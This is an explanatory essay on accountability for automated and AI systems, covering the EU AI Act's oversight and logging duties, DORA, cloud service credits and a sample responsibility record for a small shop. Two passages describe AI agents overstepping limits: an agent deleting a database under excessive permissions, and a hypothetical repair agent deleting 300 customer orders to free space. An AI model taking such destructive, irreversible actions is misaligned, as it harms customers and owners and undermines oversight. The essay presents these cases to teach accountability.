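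AI systems bring few duties unless they are also high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The introductory text describes these components as protecting people, property or the infrastructure itself, though the infrastructure can function without them. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that repairs a spending tracker would not qualify. Most load-balancing software would not qualify either, even if its failure stopped thousands of businesses from working.

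For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.
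- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report serious incidents.

Article 26 deals with part of Elish's concern, because it doesn't let a company name an overseer who lacks the power to intervene. But the article can't ensure that the oversight works, which Ben Green doubts is generally possible. Under the Act, a power company that buys a general-purpose agent and turns it into a safety component takes on the provider's duties, so it can't avoid responsibility that way.

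These rules do not apply yet. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay wanted time to finish the technical standards that companies will use to comply. Until then, owners have to decide for themselves who keeps the logs and who can stop the system.

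### How DORA differs

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates businesses that depend on the technology. Since January 2025 it has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms, trading venues and most other financial companies, and it covers all their information technology, with or without AI.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Automation that follows fixed human-written rules | Probably outside | Inside |
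| Who answers within the company | The deployer must assign trained people with authority | The board has ultimate responsibility for technology risk |
| Outside suppliers | Providers have their own duties | The financial company stays fully responsible, and supervisors can also oversee suppliers they consider critical |
| Reporting a failure | Usually within 15 days, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
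| Telling customers | Not a general duty after an outage | Without undue delay, if a major incident affects their financial interests |

Knight Capital's router followed code that people had written, so if a European firm lost money in the same way today, the AI Act would probably not apply, but DORA would. Under DORA, the firm's board could not escape responsibility by blaming a technician for missing a server. DORA also requires firms to test their important systems and plan how to restore them, which the AI Act mostly leaves to other laws.

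DORA applies whether or not a program counts as AI, but it covers only the financial industry. Another EU directive, NIS2, requires many cloud, telephone and energy companies to report significant incidents, whether or not AI was involved. The shop is neither a bank nor critical infrastructure, so it would have to rely mainly on its contracts and on general consumer and data protection law.

Neither the AI Act nor DORA entitles customers to compensation for an outage, but the information DORA gives them can help them make a claim under another law.

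### What service credits leave out

Cloud providers usually promise a certain availability in their contracts and credit the customer if the service falls short. Suppose the shop pays its provider €6,000 a month and gets back 10% of that if availability drops below 99.9%, 25% if it drops below 99%, and all of it below 95%. An outage as long as Microsoft 365's, 23 hours and 50 minutes, would reduce availability to 96.7% in a 30-day month, so the shop would receive €1,500 off a later bill. If the shop normally makes €2,000 profit an hour, it would lose about €47,700, and the credit would cover about 3% of that. The shop would have to be down for more than 36 hours to get the whole monthly fee back.

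Customers can get credits without proving fault, although credits are worth nothing on a free service. Many contracts also make credits the only remedy for lost availability and put a low cap on other claims. The shop then bears its lost sales, its staff's overtime, the work of reconstructing orders, and the loss of customers who don't come back.

People without a contract get even less. When the Microsoft 365 outage led British hospitals to cancel operations, the patients could not claim a credit from Microsoft because they had no agreement with it. They would have to claim against the hospital or rely on general negligence law, where they might need to show who was careless, which is hard when the evidence is in a company's private logs.

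Contracts also commonly exclude failures that the customer caused, so a provider that attributes a failure to "user error" may owe the customer nothing. If the shop let Kiro work under a role with too many permissions and Kiro deleted the shop's database, the provider could call it user error, as Amazon did with its own incident. The servers would have been available throughout, so the shop would probably get no credit.

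The EU's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. When judging whether a product was defective, courts must take account of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability simply by arguing that the machine had changed since it was sold, as in Matthias's lift example. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and private data, but not a business's lost sales, so it wouldn't help the shop.

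The shop can negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance. If it expects one day-long outage every five years, the average loss is about €9,500 a year, which roughly indicates what insurance might be worth. Large customers can often get better terms than small ones, which may have to accept the standard contract.

### A responsibility record for the shop

Neither the law nor the contract names the individuals who should answer for the system's actions, so the owners have to name them. They can do this in a one-page record written before anything fails. The people in the example record are invented.

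| Duty | Person | Power the person needs | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the policy | Ines, the owner | To change goals, limits and budgets | A limit set too high, or a goal that leaves out something important |
| Approves the automation | Omar, head of engineering | To refuse any program or withdraw its permissions | Every program he lets run, including what it is able to delete |
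| Holds the stop control | The engineer on call, named in a weekly rota | To stop any program without asking first | A late stop, if the alarm and the control both worked |
| Receives alarms | The same engineer, then Omar if nobody replies within ten minutes | To wake colleagues and call suppliers | An alarm that nobody followed up |
| Keeps the logs | Lena, head of finance | Storage that neither engineers nor agents can alter | Missing or changed records |
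| Reports to those harmed | Paul, head of customer service | To publish a notice and pay refunds up to €10,000 | A late or incomplete explanation |

No one should be listed in the last column without the matching power. If Paul needed Ines's permission for every refund, customers would be angry with him about delays he couldn't prevent. The logs are the evidence for judging Omar's approvals, so he doesn't keep them. The engineer on call does not answer for an unnecessary stop made in good faith.

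The record also needs a rule for automated actions that no other row covers. Here, Ines answers for them. She can't have foreseen them, so she may not deserve blame, but she must explain them to customers and put them right. The shop updates the record whenever one of these people leaves or a program gets new permissions, because an outdated name is useless.

Suppose the shop's repair agent gets an alert at 2:00 am that the database is running out of space. It deletes data it has classified as old, including the records of 300 orders placed since the last backup at 1:00. An alarm goes off at 2:04, and the engineer on call stops the agent at 2:14. By 3:00, she has restored the backup, but it doesn't contain the 300 orders.

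Lena's logs show which command deleted the data and that the agent's account had permission to run it. Omar approved that permission in March for a different job and never withdrew it, so he answers for it. Ines answers for the policy, which had no rule against deleting orders. The engineer has nothing to explain because she responded within the ten minutes the shop allows.

The order records are missing, so Paul gets the names of the 300 customers from the company that processes the shop's payments. By noon he has written to each of them to say what happened, whether the shop charged them, and how to get a refund or have the order sent. Because the deleted orders contained names and addresses, he also asks a lawyer whether the shop must notify the data protection authority, which it would have to do within 72 hours.

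Because of the record, Omar withdraws the permission that morning, and Ines asks him for a list of every other program that can delete an order. If the shop had written only "user error" in its incident report, it might have given the engineer a warning and left the permission in place.
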